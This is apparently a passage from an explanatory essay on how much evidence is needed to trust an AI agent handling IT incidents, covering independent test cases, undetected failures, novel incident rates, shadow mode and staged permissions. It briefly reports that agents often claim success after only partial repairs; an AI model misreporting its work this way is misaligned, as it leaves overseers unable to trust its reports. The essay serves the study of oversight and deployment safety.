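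The incidents must also be independent. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for approving agents that doesn't count repeated runs of one case as new cases. If the shop runs 20 simulated incidents 15 times each, it gets 300 successes but only 20 independent cases, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14% instead of 1%.

Real incidents repeat too. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) studied a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service. Of those that recurred, 93.8% came back within 20 days, and one type occurred 22 times in a week. An agent that fixed all 22 would mainly have shown that it could fix that type of incident.

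Repeated runs can still show whether an agent is consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks, with deliberate randomness turned off where possible. Every model passed some tasks on one attempt and failed them on another. One success on a kind of incident is therefore weak evidence that the agent can handle that kind every time.

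Unnoticed failures also inflate the count of successes. If the shop notices only a share d of failures, the chance of noticing none is (1 − dp)ⁿ, and the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(dn). If it notices one failure in five, 300 apparent successes support a limit of only 5%, and it needs 1,500 to support 1%. The agent's own reports won't reveal all the missed failures, because agents often report success after a partial repair. The shop could have someone re-examine a random sample of incidents a few weeks later, when damage such as missing files has had time to appear.

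Finally, a record from supervised work describes the agent and the engineer together. Chatrath and colleagues express this as

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The overall success rate is R = ca + (1 − c)h, where c is the share of cases the agent handles alone, a is its success rate on those, and h is the success rate on cases sent to a person. Suppose the agent handles 70% of incidents alone and gets 95% of them right, and an engineer gets 90% of the rest right. The overall success rate is then 93.5%. If the engineer is removed and the agent gets only half of her incidents right, the rate falls to 81.5%.

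Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 reviews of medical records. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a person, but Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. An agent needs less help if its stated confidence better predicts which of its answers are wrong. These referral rates depend on an assumption about how accurate the human reviewers would be, so a company would have to measure that too.

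### When the system changes

A record of successful operation applies to the system that produced it. If the shop installs a new model, rewrites its runbook or moves to another hosting company, the next incident no longer comes from the same process as the last 300.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad correction to software could do unlimited damage, and that the only way to gain confidence in a correction is to run the corrected software for a long time. Under Chatrath and colleagues' method, a company that changes its rules for human review after seeing the results has to test the new rules on fresh cases.

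Suppose the shop has ten incidents a week and changes its model every six months. Each model handles about 260 incidents, so even a perfect record can't support a limit below about 1.2%. The shop could keep each model for longer, but the systems around it would still change. Rabanser and colleagues note that companies move databases, change data formats and update software tools while agents are in use, and recommend repeating tests over time. Written guides also fall behind. At Microsoft, engineers added a table of errors to a monitoring page, and for a while the troubleshooting guide didn't mention it.

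Some of the old evidence still counts after a small change. If the shop rewrites only its page on full disks, the agent's record with crashed programs probably still holds, unless the new wording leads the agent to choose the wrong page. But Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are, so nobody can calculate how much of a record carries over to a new model.

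The shop can at least save its past incidents as simulations and rerun them after every change. If the new version fails one that the old version passed, the old version's track record no longer applies to it. If it passes them all, the shop has good evidence that it can still handle those incidents, but little evidence about other kinds.

### How often a new kind of incident occurs

A clean record also leaves open how often the agent will meet something it has never seen. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. In the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about

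N₁/N

where N is the number of incidents so far and N₁ the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once.

Suppose the shop has recorded 1,000 incidents, of which 60 were the only one of their kind. An incident picked at random from the record has a 6% chance of being unlike all the others. The next incident should have about the same chance of being unlike any already recorded.

Now suppose the shop has tested its agent only on known kinds of incident, and 1,000 independent successes support a limit of 0.3%. If the agent would fail on half of the new kinds, its overall failure rate is about

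0.94 × 0.3% + 0.06 × 50% ≈ 3.3%

The overall failure rate of about 3.3% is eleven times the 0.3% limit established by testing. More tests on known kinds of case would barely help, since doubling their number would halve the limit to 0.15% but leave the overall rate at about 3.1%. Enabling the agent to recognise nine in ten of the new kinds and call the engineer would help much more. The rate would then fall to about 0.6%, counting only the agent's own failures.

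The 3.3% combines a pessimistic limit with two ordinary estimates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that this practice can mislead, but it makes little difference here because almost all of the total comes from the new kinds. The assumption that half of those would fail matters far more, and the shop has no easy way to check it.

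The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. Many more kinds will have occurred only once if the engineers give each mistaken setting its own category than if they file them all under "wrong setting". They should group two incidents together only if the same response would work for both, and should treat a combination of faults as its own kind. The runbook may cover a kind of incident that hasn't happened yet, so a new kind is not always a novel condition.

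*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that the estimate is reliable only under certain assumptions about how common the various kinds are. Like the rule of three, it also depends on future incidents coming from the same source as past ones.

New kinds of incident seem to be common in large computer services. In the Microsoft email service, 163 of 653 incidents (25%) were the first with their cause. The Good–Turing estimate would be lower, because some of those causes recurred and almost every cause is new at the start of a record. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) scored cloud incidents by their similarity to earlier ones and found that 10.7% were unlike any before and only 18.8% had a very close match.

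### What can supplement counting

If the agent's login can't delete a database, the agent can't delete it with that login, even in conditions nobody has imagined. This kind of restriction is the only evidence discussed here that doesn't depend on which incidents have already occurred. However, it covers only the forbidden action and doesn't show that the agent will do anything useful with the actions it has left.

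A company can sometimes prove such a limit mathematically. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof may contain an error, and that even a correct proof applies to a description of the system, which may not match the real one. They expected better techniques to reduce the risk of error but not the risk of a mismatch. Jer Crane of PocketOS, for example, was wrong about what his token allowed. The shop should therefore also try to delete a database in a test copy, using the agent's own login.

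**Injecting faults.** Testers can break a copy of the system on purpose instead of waiting for it to fail. Rabanser and colleagues made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models did almost as well as before, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. The researchers acknowledge covering only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice.

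Injected faults can produce situations that nobody considered when writing the runbook. Thirty known faults form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, far more than anyone would write pages for, but every combination still consists of faults that somebody thought of. Testers can use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop. *STADS* (2018) applies it to tools that test software with huge numbers of generated inputs, estimating the chance that the next input will reveal new behaviour. A low estimate means that this test generator has little left to find, but real incidents may still reveal new behaviour.

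In shadow mode, the agent receives the same alerts as the engineer and records what it would do, without acting on it, while she handles the incident. This exposes the agent to real incidents, including novel ones, without letting it do harm. The team can then compare its proposals with what worked.

Shadow mode doesn't show how an agent would handle the effects of its own actions, because only the engineer's actions are carried out. If the agent would have restarted a server but the engineer restored an earlier release, nobody sees how the agent would have dealt with the results of its restart. Chatrath and colleagues similarly conclude that a company can replay old records to compare rules for reviewing finished work, but has to run or simulate the work again if a person can intervene partway through. Shadow mode is therefore a better test of the agent's diagnosis and first step than of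 its recovery from a mistake.

Incidents of a new kind are also too rare for a trial to show how reliably the agent handles them. If 6% of incidents are novel in this way, a trial of 300 incidents will include about 18. Even if the agent proposes the right action in all 18, its failure rate on novel incidents could still be as high as 15%.

According to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), companies typically widen an agent's permissions in stages, starting in shadow mode, then letting the agent act with a person's approval at important points, and finally letting it act alone within set permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using an agent's measured performance to decide when to relax approval requirements.

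Expanding an agent's permissions in stages lets a company learn from real actions while mistakes still do little damage. The shop might first allow restarts of one server, then of any server, and later let the agent restore earlier releases. But the evidence from one stage doesn't transfer well to the next, since a thousand successful restarts are almost no evidence that the agent can handle deletions safely. The early stages don't rule out particular kinds of failure either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found every kind at both of the levels of autonomy it compared. The two levels differed in the form the failures took, how far they spread and whether anyone could undo them.

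The shop could complete the stages for restarts and releases in a year or two. It would never collect enough evidence for deletions this way, so it would have to keep requiring approval for them or make them reversible.

### People were never held to this standard

It can seem unfair to require a machine to handle 30,000 incidents without a mistake, because nobody requires that of an engineer before she goes on call. Companies interview her, have her watch a colleague for a few weeks and then put her on call. Pilots and reactor operators take regular simulator tests, but those tests couldn't show an error rate as low as one in 10,000 either.

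The objection is right about how low the failure rate must be. If the alternative is a person who makes mistakes, the machine only has to fail less often than that person. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, giving the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk because human surgeons often fail. About 30 independent successes would show that a machine does better than HSE's typical operator, who fails on one alarm in ten. Showing that it does better than an engineer who fails once in 100 incidents would take only about 300.

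But the objection is weaker as a reason to accept less evidence. Employers have long experience of how people behave when they are confused, and a new model may resemble its predecessor less than a new engineer resembles earlier ones. An engineer's mistakes also affect only the incidents she handles. If thousands of companies use the same model, one flaw could cause the same mistake at all of them, and each could have a clean record only because the condition that triggers the flaw has not yet occurred.

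The comparison also has to include new kinds of incident. Suppose 6% of incidents are of a new kind, and the engineer fails on 20% of those and 1% of the rest. Her overall failure rate is about 2.1%. The agent fails on 50% of the new kinds and 0.3% of the rest, so its overall rate is higher, at about 3.3%, even though it does better on 94% of incidents. If the agent handled the known kinds and the engineer handled the new ones, the combined rate would be about 1.5%, lower than either alone. But the shop would need a reliable way to tell new kinds of incident from known ones before the agent acts.
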